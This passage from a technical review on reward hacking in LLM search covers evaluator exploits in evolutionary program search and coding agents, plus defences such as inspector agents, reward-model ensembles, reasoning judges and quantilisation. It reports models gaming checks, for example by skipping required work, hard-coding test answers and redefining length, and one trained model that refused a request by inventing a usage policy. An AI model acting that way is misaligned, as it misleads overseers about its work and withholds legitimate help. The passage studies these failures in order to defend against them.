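A prompt that contains earlier programs is much longer than one that contains only the task. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. With the same number of tokens, best-of-N therefore gets about six times as many attempts.

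The researchers compared the methods at budgets of 28 to 48 million tokens, after removing programs that exploited the evaluator. Evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task and was slightly behind in one. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

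These results don't show a budget at which evolution loses its advantage. Its scores were still rising at the end of the comparison, while doubling the number of independent samples added less than 4% on every task. The size of the advantage also depended on the model. On a task about planning data transfers, evolution was at most 5% ahead with GPT-5 mini but 53% to 59% ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

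Evolutionary search may hold up better than beam search because its evaluator measures what a complete program does instead of predicting how an unfinished answer will turn out. Errors then come mostly from loopholes in the evaluator, and the researchers had removed as many of those as they could.

Some of the benefit may also come from showing the model earlier programs, whatever their scores. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) budgeted $20 per method for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of them. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts are uncertain.

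The same researchers found the winner's curse in methods that search for ways to combine several language model calls to solve competition problems. The search evaluated each design three times. When the researchers evaluated the winning designs ten times, the designs' measured accuracy on the same problems fell. All of the winning designs also did worse than a simple majority vote on new problems.

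### When one exploit takes over a run

One of the tasks in these experiments was to schedule 300 database transactions, split into three workloads of 100, so that they finish quickly. The evaluator didn't check that a schedule contained every transaction. As *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) had reported, the highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297. It scored 21,277, compared with 4,386 for the best program that scheduled every transaction.

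In the later paper, Oved and colleagues checked the winning programs on all five tasks:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules with missing transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that sent no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | Plans that misstated their own cost | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling work on servers | Serving only 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
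| Packing circles in a square | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators of the last two tasks checked the programs' output themselves. For transaction scheduling, removing the exploits reduced the largest lead over independent sampling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

The 8,000 independent samples apparently contained no comparable exploit, since their best score was only about a fifth of the exploit's. The numbers are too small to tell whether feedback leads to exploits sooner. Each run produced 200 programs, and three of the 120 runs found the exploit, or one discovery per 8,000 programs. At that rate, 8,000 independent samples would miss the exploit 37% of the time.

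Feedback had a clearer effect after the discovery. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates. If the winner of a best-of-N search is invalid, the runner-up may well be a good answer, but in an evolutionary search the runner-up is likely to be related to the winner and to have the same fault.

Coding agents that repeatedly revise their programs to pass tests face a similar problem. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. More search steps did not eliminate the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, and in the worst tenth of cases the gap often grew. One program that was meant to be a compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

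Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it could reflect the difficulty of making features work together. The gap can also grow while both pass rates improve. The experiment has no best-of-N comparison, so it can't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

### What AlphaEvolve's users reported

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but it found ways around this. One user reported that a program had defined a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. The evaluator could then run unchanged and still measure the wrong thing. Another user said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

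Before each experiment, a separate agent checked the setup for known loopholes. It caught many common ones, but new exploits still appeared during the search. Users often began with a short trial run, looked at pictures of the objects it produced, and restarted with a corrected evaluator. They also added penalties and secondary measures to rule out invalid results.

Some changes to the evaluator were meant to give the search more feedback. One user wanted to cut all the edges of a geometric figure with as few planes as possible, but a score that counted only complete solutions gave the search too little guidance. The user and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, though partial credit can guide the search towards a loophole just as well as towards a solution.

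Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work on 67 mathematical problems. Some conditions, such as a function never being negative, must hold everywhere, but the evaluator can test only a limited number of points. A search can then find a function that passes at every tested point but is negative in between. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models.

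Georgiev and colleagues conclude that evaluators need careful design. They also had independent evidence about the winning constructions for one family of problems, which concerned Kakeya sets over finite fields (sets that contain a line in every direction). A second AI system, Deep Think, derived formulas for the sizes of the sets, and the researchers compared these with computed sizes. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that could be verified in the proof checker Lean. Checking such a proof would catch a false result however many candidates the search had tried, and only the winner needs one.

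Neither report gives the number of programs that were exploits, so we can't calculate a failure rate per query from them. The way cases are selected can also bias the evidence. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour from various fields, many of them previously unpublished. It shows what kinds of exploits occur, but it may overrepresent them because researchers have little reason to submit an account of an uneventful run. Exploits can also be undercounted, since one that nobody notices is recorded as a success.

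### An agent that inspects the candidates

Vesper, a program-search system from May 2026, checks for exploits during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Flagged programs cannot become parents of later ones, so a detected exploit doesn't spread.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested this on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. The researchers ran every setting twice, with a budget of 40 million tokens per search. They also varied whether the agents writing the programs could look up past attempts in a database.

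| Model writing the programs | Inspector | Database | Programs per run | Flagged | Best valid result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | Yes | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
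| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | Yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

Only the stronger model produced programs that the inspector flagged. Without the inspector, this model's highest raw score was over 10 billion. Although the inspector used the weaker model, it stopped every program with an obviously impossible score. This is encouraging, but an exploit that raises the score by 1% would be much harder to recognise than one that raises it to billions.

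Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that inspection helped the stronger model. The best valid results in the table don't support this, because searches without an inspector did at least as well once the researchers discarded all scores above 3. That cutoff works only because circle packing has a known range of plausible results. Inspection also left fewer tokens for new programs.

Oved and colleagues found no exploits in the 120 circle-packing runs they checked, in which the evaluator verified each packing. The comparison is rough because the models and search systems differed, but it suggests that a better evaluator may remove much of the need for an inspector.

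The flagged shares are close to a failure rate per query, but they depend on the inspector's judgement, and the paper doesn't report the inspector's error rate. If the inspector caught 95% of the exploits in the first setting, it would have missed about five per run. Programs that pass inspection can become parents, so the search also receives pass-or-fail feedback from the inspector. Over a long run, the search could favour exploits that the inspector misses.

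## Which defences against query attacks carry over

The owner of an image classifier loses nothing if an attacker's search fails, so they can hide the scores, distort them or refuse suspicious queries. The operator of a best-of-N system owns the reward model but also runs the search, and wants it to find good answers. If a defence only makes the search less effective, the operator could get the same result with less compute by reducing N. A useful defence has to penalise bad answers more than good ones, which adversarial training tries to do by changing the reward model itself.

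### Hidden and rounded scores

The simplest defence is to return only the label. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) attacked a classifier of small images that returned only labels. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average, and a label-only version of NES needed 325,200. Hiding scores therefore makes an attack take many queries, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to make them.

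Best-of-N needs scores to choose the winner, though the base model never receives them. An evolutionary system could leave the scores out of its prompts to the language model, but it would still use them to decide which programs to improve.

Rounding the scores does change the outcome. In the earlier example, the reward model ranks answers perfectly except that the top 1% are worthless. With exact scores, the expected true reward was 0.81 at N = 10, 0.51 at N = 64 and almost zero at N = 1,000. If the operator rounds so coarsely that the highest-scoring 10% of answers all get the top grade, and breaks ties at random, the expected true reward is 0.84 at N = 10 and 0.85 at both larger values of N, because nine out of ten answers with the top grade are good.

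This only works if the top grade is wide enough. If it covered just the highest 1%, every winner at a large N would be worthless. But a wide grade also limits accurate reward models, and even a perfect one would never get beyond an average of 0.95. To set the width, the operator would need a rough idea of how many answers the reward model overrates.

Rounding also removes feedback from an adaptive search. If one more technical term or numbered list no longer changes the grade, the search has to find several such features at once. It also has to find several real improvements at once, so the operator can't expect rounding to slow only the exploits.

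### Noise that the search can select

Score-based attacks on images compare inputs that are almost identical, so a little random noise can hide the difference between their scores. Javeri and colleagues tested this defence against attacks with 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack fooled an ImageNet classifier on 99.5% of photographs without a defence, and on 83.5% with noise added to either the input or the output. Noise worked better on small images with a different limit on changes to the image, where its success rate fell from 87.8% to 24.9% with input noise and 21.0% with output noise. Output noise also lowered the success rate of an attack that alters only a few pixels, from 79.8% to 68.6% on the small images, but input noise didn't help (82.9%).

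Adding random noise to a model's outputs mainly raises the number of queries an attacker needs, because the attacker can send the same input repeatedly and average the results. Averaging a hundred results reduces independent noise to a tenth of its original size.

The candidates in best-of-N usually differ a lot, and noise too weak to change their order has no effect. Stronger noise adds another error to the score, and the search tends to select candidates whose scores it raises. In Hu and Tang's model, where quality and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1, the winner of 16 candidates is 1.25 points better than the average candidate. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers this lead to 1.02 but raises the winner's lead in score from 2.50 to 3.06, which makes the search look more successful even though its answers are worse.

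The robot experiments by Khattar and colleagues show this effect, although they used noise as a source of error, not as a defence. They added independent, zero-mean noise to each coordinate of an object's predicted position. With this noise, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of safely completed episodes by only 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6 points when the simulator was accurate, so the noise removed most of the benefit of searching.

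In one task, placing a frying pan, the average predicted reward of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The researchers picked this task because the effect was strong, but the average over all 60 tasks doesn't have that selection bias.

Noise can be useful if the operator wants weaker selection. Adding independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail falls exponentially, makes best-of-N choose each candidate with a probability proportional to

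e^(score / scale of the noise)

This is the softer selection that Khattar and colleagues tried, with moderate benefits. It helps because it follows the scores less closely, not because the noise hides anything.

### Scores that mislead the attacker

Two defences from 2026 distort the scores systematically, so that an attacker can't remove the distortion by averaging. Dashed Line Defense, by Fu and colleagues, keeps the classifier's label but changes the margin between the two highest scores. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length 6. Within each interval it switches back and forth between two rules, using narrow bands. If x is the distance between the true margin and the start of its interval, the rules are

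reported margin = start + 1.8 + 0.7 · x

reported margin = start + 1.8 − 0.3 · x

An attacker tries to lower the margin. If the true margin falls from about 3 to about 2, both in bands that use the second rule, the reported margin rises from 0.9 to 1.2. An attack that accepts only decreases in the reported margin will therefore reject a step that lowered the true one.

Square Attack with 2,500 queries reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 1.6% on images it had originally classified correctly. With Dashed Line Defense, accuracy was 72.3%. The best of Fu and colleagues' three adaptations of the attack, which sometimes accepts a step that looks worse, lowered this to 60.9%. An older defence reversed the direction of the scores within every interval, and its accuracy dropped from 73.4% to 22.2% when the attack sometimes reversed its own rule.

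Gradient confusion, by Javeri and colleagues, calculates new probabilities for each input. These keep the same top label, differ from the original probabilities by at most 0.5 in total, and are chosen to turn the gradient an attacker would infer as far as possible from the true one. During Square Attack, the average angle between the two gradients stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. The researchers proved that a random search taking very small steps misjudges at least a fraction of them equal to the angle divided by 180 degrees, which is about 15% here. On the small images, the attack's success rate fell from 87.8% to 4.2%. On ImageNet, the better of two attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 30.1% of the time.

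Neither defence can mislead best-of-N, because blind sampling doesn't estimate a gradient or decide whether to accept a step. It only uses the order of the scores. A distortion therefore affects the selection only if it changes that order, and then it makes the selection worse for good and bad answers alike. Applying Dashed Line Defense to a reward model's scores would amount to crude rounding, because it would keep the intervals in order but scramble the scores inside each one.

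Dashed Line Defense would probably also fail against adaptive search with a language model. Its theory assumes that each step changes the scores only slightly, so that the attack rarely jumps into the next interval. This is reasonable for small changes to an image, but a language model that rewrites a paragraph or a program can change the score a great deal in one step. The distorted scores would slow down a search that made small edits, but they would also cause it to miss real improvements.

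### Detecting runs of similar queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner measured their label-only attacks while testing a detector. It relies on the fact that attacks send many versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do:

1. Store the recent queries from each account.
2. Use a neural network to turn every image into a list of numbers, so that altered versions of an image end up close together.
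3. Calculate the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest predecessors.
4. Close the account if the distance is below a threshold, which the researchers set so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it.

The detector caught NES 6,377 times per successful attack and the Boundary Attack 288 times, or about once every 51 queries in both cases. That is close to the maximum for a method that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The attacks still succeeded, but the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

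*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence against attackers with many accounts. The defence compares queries from all users. It computes a fingerprint from pieces of each image, and nearly identical images have nearly identical fingerprints. It detected most attacks after two to six queries. When the system also refused every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded.

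Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* how attackers can use the refusals. An attacker learns from each refusal that two queries were too similar, and can adjust the size of the changes until the system accepts them, then continue the attack with queries just far enough apart. The best of these attacks raised the success rate against four such defences, including Blacklight, from almost zero to almost 100%. Detectors can also flag innocent users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which naturally resemble each other.

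An operator who runs the search doesn't need to detect it, because the operator sees every query and sets N. A similarity detector would also tend to flag ordinary searches, since all the candidates answer the same prompt. Detection may be useful if one company hosts a reward model and its customers run the searches. Even then, limiting the number of answers a customer may score per prompt would be simpler and harder to evade than a similarity detector, provided that customers can't disguise the prompt.

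Similarity may still be useful as a warning. In the evolutionary run where the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, comparing the leading programs would have shown that they were closely related. Someone would still have had to read one, because programs that share a correct solution can also resemble each other.

### Certificates for small edits

The defences so far depend on what an attacker tries. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter presented in 2019 in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, comes with a guarantee against every attack within a certain distance. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different normal noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the second most common. No change shorter than

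(σ/2) · (z(p₁) − z(p₂))

can alter the result, where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If the top label appears on 99% of the copies and one other label on the remaining 1%, the guaranteed distance is 2.3σ. This equals the distance to the nearest error that a flat boundary would imply, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label for 49% of ImageNet test images against changes of length up to 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a change of length 0.5 moves each colour value by about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

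A similar guarantee is possible for a reward model. Suppose the operator scores many copies of an answer, each of which keeps every word with probability k and blanks out the rest, and then averages the scores. If two answers of equal length differ in m words, a copy of one is identical to the corresponding copy of the other whenever it keeps none of those words. The two average scores therefore differ by at most

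(range of scores) · (1 − (1 − k)^m)

With k = 10%, a single changed word can move the score by at most 10% of the range. The limit rises to 41% for five changed words and 88% for 20. Two independently written answers typically differ in hundreds of places, so the limit for them is practically the whole range. Even this weak guarantee requires a reward model that can score an answer reliably with 90% of its words missing.

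The guarantee also suits best-of-N poorly because it preserves a model's errors as well as its correct outputs. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly, the guarantee keeps the label correct under small changes to the image. But if a reward model overrates a long, confident and false answer, the same kind of guarantee only ensures that it also overrates similar answers.

Smoothing, which averages the scores of reworded copies of an answer, could still remove errors that depend on exact wording. In one experiment on process reward models, rewording the solutions removed about 43% of the score gain. Smoothing should therefore help most against searches that edit words, and much less against false claims that survive any rewording. It also takes a lot of compute, since best-of-64 with 16 copies of each answer requires 1,024 reward model evaluations.

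### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the others. The operator can add an ensemble to best-of-N without changing anything else, and the defence doesn't depend on keeping secrets from an attacker.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five small reward models, again using a larger reward model as the judge. The five models learned from the same data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The researchers compared three ways of combining their scores:

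- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus half the variance of the five scores

The experiments used best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples and were repeated with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human annotators. As N grew, the true reward never fell when the ensemble used its members' lowest score or applied a variance penalty. When it used their average score, the true reward eventually fell if the labels were noisy. At the largest N, the ensembles' true reward was up to 30% higher than the single models' average with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones.

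This is the best direct evidence for any of these defences, because it covers blind sampling at very large budgets. But the experiment reversed labels at random, so it left out an important source of shared errors. Human annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, and all five models would learn those.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They trained five language models from scratch and made several reward models from each, so they could compare ensembles whose members had more or less in common. All the reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two built from different language models gave their highest scores to different responses in more than half of the best-of-16 searches.

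In a summarisation task, best-of-N with at most 64 samples beat the base model in 85.3% of comparisons with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built from five. The failures appeared in reinforcement learning, which moved the output much further from the base model. Answers in list form made up about 8% of the human preference data but roughly half of the trained model's answers, whether the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three individual members. Summaries doubled in length. Every member had learned to reward these features, so combining the members didn't help.

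Eisenstein and colleagues also found a problem with taking the lowest score. Training determines only the differences between scores, so one model may score all the answers to a prompt ten points lower than the others do. The lowest score then always comes from that model, and the ensemble behaves like a single reward model. To prevent this, the researchers added a term to the training loss that keeps scores near zero.

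Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared errors cost. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces the variance as much as this number of independent judges would:

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

In the researchers' tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and at that level even 100 judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The judges may be somewhat more independent than this, because the researchers measured errors against another trained judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

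If errors are roughly normal, the largest error among N candidates grows with the square root of variance times log N. Dividing the variance by 1.5 therefore means it takes about N^1.5 candidates, rather than N, to produce an error of the same size. A single judge at N = 100 is about as exposed as the four judges at N = 1,000. Four independent judges would not be that exposed until N = 100 million.

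Penalising disagreement between judges doesn't correct an error they all share. If every judge gives confident answers two extra points, the scores are the same as if those answers really were two points better, so no calculation on the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that only outside evidence of quality can reveal a shared error.

They also compared ways of combining scores from five judges on school-level word problems, with 32 answers per problem from a very small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Ranking answers by the lowest score any judge gave them, or penalising disagreement between judges, gave 10.8%, which isn't distinguishable from the average's result on 120 problems. About 37% of the problems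 had a correct answer among the 32 candidates, so every method failed on most of the problems it could have got right.

The tests that accompany *HARVE* also show shared errors. Removing expressions of uncertainty from an answer fooled several of the eight open reward models. One preferred the good answer in only 21% of such pairs and another in 40%, where guessing would give 50%. An ensemble of those two would probably favour overconfident answers more reliably than either does alone.

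Adaptive search makes the judges' shared errors matter more because it can keep adding whatever they all overrate. Afrin and Shihab's guarantees cover adaptive search only if the errors stay as well behaved after the search reacts to earlier scores as they were before, and an exploit would violate that condition. Coste and colleagues found a similar limit in reinforcement learning, where ensembles reduced the decline in true reward but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

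### Judges that reason before scoring

A reward model usually produces its score in a single step. A reasoning judge first writes out an analysis of the answer, so it may notice when confident prose describes a false mechanism. This approach relies on the extra reasoning to correct the judge's mistakes, and it uses far more computation per answer.

*Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tested whether extra computation is better used for the judge's reasoning or for more samples. With comparable total computation, reasoning judges that chose among 8 answers did better than direct judges that chose among 64. The smaller N is also an advantage in itself, because the search draws fewer answers that the judge might overrate.

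Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied much stronger optimisation pressure. They trained language models by reinforcement learning on the scores of small judges, and used a larger reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, to supply the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell, as usual, when the judges scored directly, but kept rising to a very high level with reasoning judges.

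The researchers then read the answers and found that one trained model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This fooled both the small and large judges, as well as GPT-4.1, which preferred the model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in around 90% of comparisons. The judges' instructions already contained a rule against answers designed to win high scores.

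More reasoning therefore removed the simple exploits but left one that worked on several judges. Longer reasoning also produced trained models that the large judge scored higher, but those scores mean little if the exploit also worked on the large judge.

Best-of-N is much less likely than the training to find this exploit. The training ran for up to 1,200 steps, with at least 1,024 scored answers per step, and made successful answers more common as it went. A base model asked for a poem rarely responds with a fictitious policy and a review of its own refusal, and best-of-64 can make such a response at most 64 times as likely. An evolutionary search that shows a language model the highest-scoring answers so far could develop the same exploit in stages.

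### The verdicts for blind and adaptive search

In the table, "experiment" means that researchers measured the effect in that kind of search, and "reasoning" means that the verdict follows from how the defence works. The table lists reinforcement learning, which also uses scores to shape later answers, where it is the only source of evidence.

| Defence | Assumption | Blind sampling | Adaptive search |
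|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding scores | The attacker has no other way to get them | Impossible, since selection needs them (reasoning) | Slows the search for good answers too (reasoning) |
| Rounding scores | Most answers with the top grade are good | Can prevent a collapse at large N (reasoning) | Removes feedback about good and bad features alike (reasoning) |
| Random noise | The attacker compares nearly identical inputs | Harmful when strong enough to matter (experiment with a robot) | Slows the search, and the search can select the noise (reasoning) |
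| Dashed Line Defense, gradient confusion | The attacker moves in small steps and sees only distorted scores | No protection (reasoning) | Little protection when candidates change a lot at each step (reasoning) |
| Query detection | The defender doesn't know who is searching | Unnecessary (reasoning) | Unnecessary, though similarity can reveal a spreading exploit (reasoning) |
| Randomised smoothing | The attack is a small edit of a correctly judged input | Little protection (reasoning) | May help against word edits, but not against new answers (reasoning) |
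| Ensembles | The members make different mistakes | Helps, and delays the decline (experiment) | Helps less, because shared errors remain (reinforcement learning) |
| Longer reasoning | More thought corrects the judge's mistakes | Helps at small N (experiment) | Stops simple exploits but not elaborate ones (reinforcement learning) |

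## Selection rules and budget caps that limit the search

The operator of a best-of-N system runs the search and can choose to weaken it. The simplest way is to cap N, which ensures that no answer is more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that this protection depends on keeping N fixed.

Lowering N also means the search finds fewer good answers. Held-out prompts with known answers can help an operator choose N, as in the tests by Gui and colleagues, but N still determines both how many candidates are drawn and how strongly the selection favors high scores. Several researchers have therefore proposed rules that draw many candidates but do not always return the one with the highest score.

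### Choosing at random among the top answers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in a 2016 workshop paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Taylor wrote about AI agents choosing actions, but the rule works for answers too:

1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Keep the highest-scoring share q, rounded up to a whole number of answers.
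3. Return one of these at random.

With q = 1 this is the base model, and with q = 1/N it is best-of-N. A quantiliser makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base model. If every answer causes some harm, which may be zero but not negative, it follows that

average harm of the quantiliser ≤ (average harm of the base model) / q

The bound holds for any N and any reward model, however badly it scores the harmful answers. In the earlier example, where overrated false answers make up 1% of the base model's output, a quantiliser with q = 10% returns one at most 10% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also asks how to estimate the expected error and how to decide how much risk to accept, neither of which can be determined from the bound.

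*When to use quantilization* explains why a quantiliser achieves the highest average score of any rule that makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely. The quantiliser gives the top answers the full increase and never selects the others. Best-of-10 and a quantiliser with q = 10% both make an answer at most ten times as likely, but the selected answer's average percentile by score is the 91st for best-of-10 and approaches the 95th for the quantiliser. The quantiliser needs far more than ten candidates to approach that level.

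In the earlier example of a reward model that ranks answers perfectly except for a worthless top 1%, best-of-N reached an expected true reward of at most 0.81. With many candidates, a quantiliser reaches

1 − q/2 − 0.00995/q

for q of at least 1%. This peaks at 0.86 when q is about 14%, and more candidates do not lower it. But q still matters, since the result is 0.78 for q = 5% and zero for q = 1%. Coarse rounding with random tie-breaking is a form of quantilisation, which is why it also prevented the collapse in this example.

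The bound on harm does not always translate into a bound on true reward. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended Taylor's theorem to cover this. Suppose that the reward model overrates the base model's answers by at most k on average, and never underrates an answer by more than c. The quantiliser's average true reward is then at least

average proxy score − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

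With q = 10%, letting the reward model underrate answers by up to one point weakens the guarantee by nine points, because underestimates can offset large overestimates in the average k. If this underrating has no limit, there is no guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated control tasks with misleading proxy scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the goal was to travel far without falling. The quantilisers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy score, but in two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task in which the theorem's condition held. Carey notes that a trained quantiliser only approximates the ideal one.

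### Soft best-of-N, with five candidates

Soft best-of-N gives every candidate a chance of winning, just as adding Gumbel noise to the scores does. It returns answer i with probability

e^(λ · score of i) / (sum of e^(λ · score) over all N answers)

With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the rule approaches best-of-N.

Draws 4 to 8 from the blue sky example have proxy scores of 7.4, 6.0, 1.2, 8.6 and 6.7 and true rewards of 9, 6, 0, 2 and 8, so draw 7 is the overrated one. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the reward model scored draw 7 correctly, at 2.

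| Rule | Chance of returning draw 7 | Average true reward | Average true reward if draw 7 scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Soft, λ = 1 | 66% | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Soft, λ = 0.25 | 33% | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Random among the top three | 33% | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Random among all five | 20% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The best value of λ for these five answers is about 0.25, but using it would lose 2.2 points if the reward model had made no serious mistake. Every rule that uses the scores returns draw 7 more often than a random choice would. Softer selection limits the damage from an overrated answer but does not identify which answer is overrated.

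Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a method called HedgeTune for choosing λ or N. It needs a set of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, and the true rewards may come from a judge that is too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune replaces each score with its quantile u and looks for the point at which more selection stops helping. If Q(u) is the average true reward at quantile u, the condition for best-of-N is

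∫ Q(u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0, from 0 to 1

The left side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with N. For soft selection, the condition is zero covariance between the true reward and the quantile among the answers the rule returns. Increasing λ slightly moves probability towards higher scores, which helps only if the higher-scoring answers in that group also tend to be better.

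A related rule, Best-of-Poisson, draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many samples. When the scores are quantiles, its KL divergence is at most about 0.007 higher than the lowest possible for the same average score. The operator only has to choose μ.

The expected true reward of best-of-N can have both a peak and a trough, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one or the other for any bounded true reward. Suppose that answers are worth 1 if they score between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.07 at N = 30 and almost 1 at N = 10,000. Gui and colleagues proved that a single turning point is certain only if Q itself changes direction at most once. A developer should therefore calculate the whole curve for the calibration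 data instead of accepting the first solution of the equation.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and altered the scores so that the proxy score and the true reward moved in opposite directions in the top 5%. From about N = 50 onward, soft selection with the best λ produced roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the judge. Well-chosen parameters avoided the decline at large N, but if a reward model always disagreed with the judge, the best setting was λ = 0, which turns the search off.

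### Coverage and the pessimistic rule

Calibration finds a setting that works for the answers in the calibration set. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for a guarantee against any reward model with a given average error. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. The other quantity they use is coverage, which measures how easily the base model produces the answers we want. If q* is an ideal model and p is the base model, the coverage coefficient is

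C = average of q*(y)/p(y) over answers y from q*

For example, suppose the base model is right 10% of the time and the ideal model gives only the base model's correct answers, in the same relative proportions. Each correct answer is ten times as likely under the ideal model, so C = 10. A smaller C means better coverage.

Apart from constant factors, best-of-N falls short of the ideal model's true reward by at most

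C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

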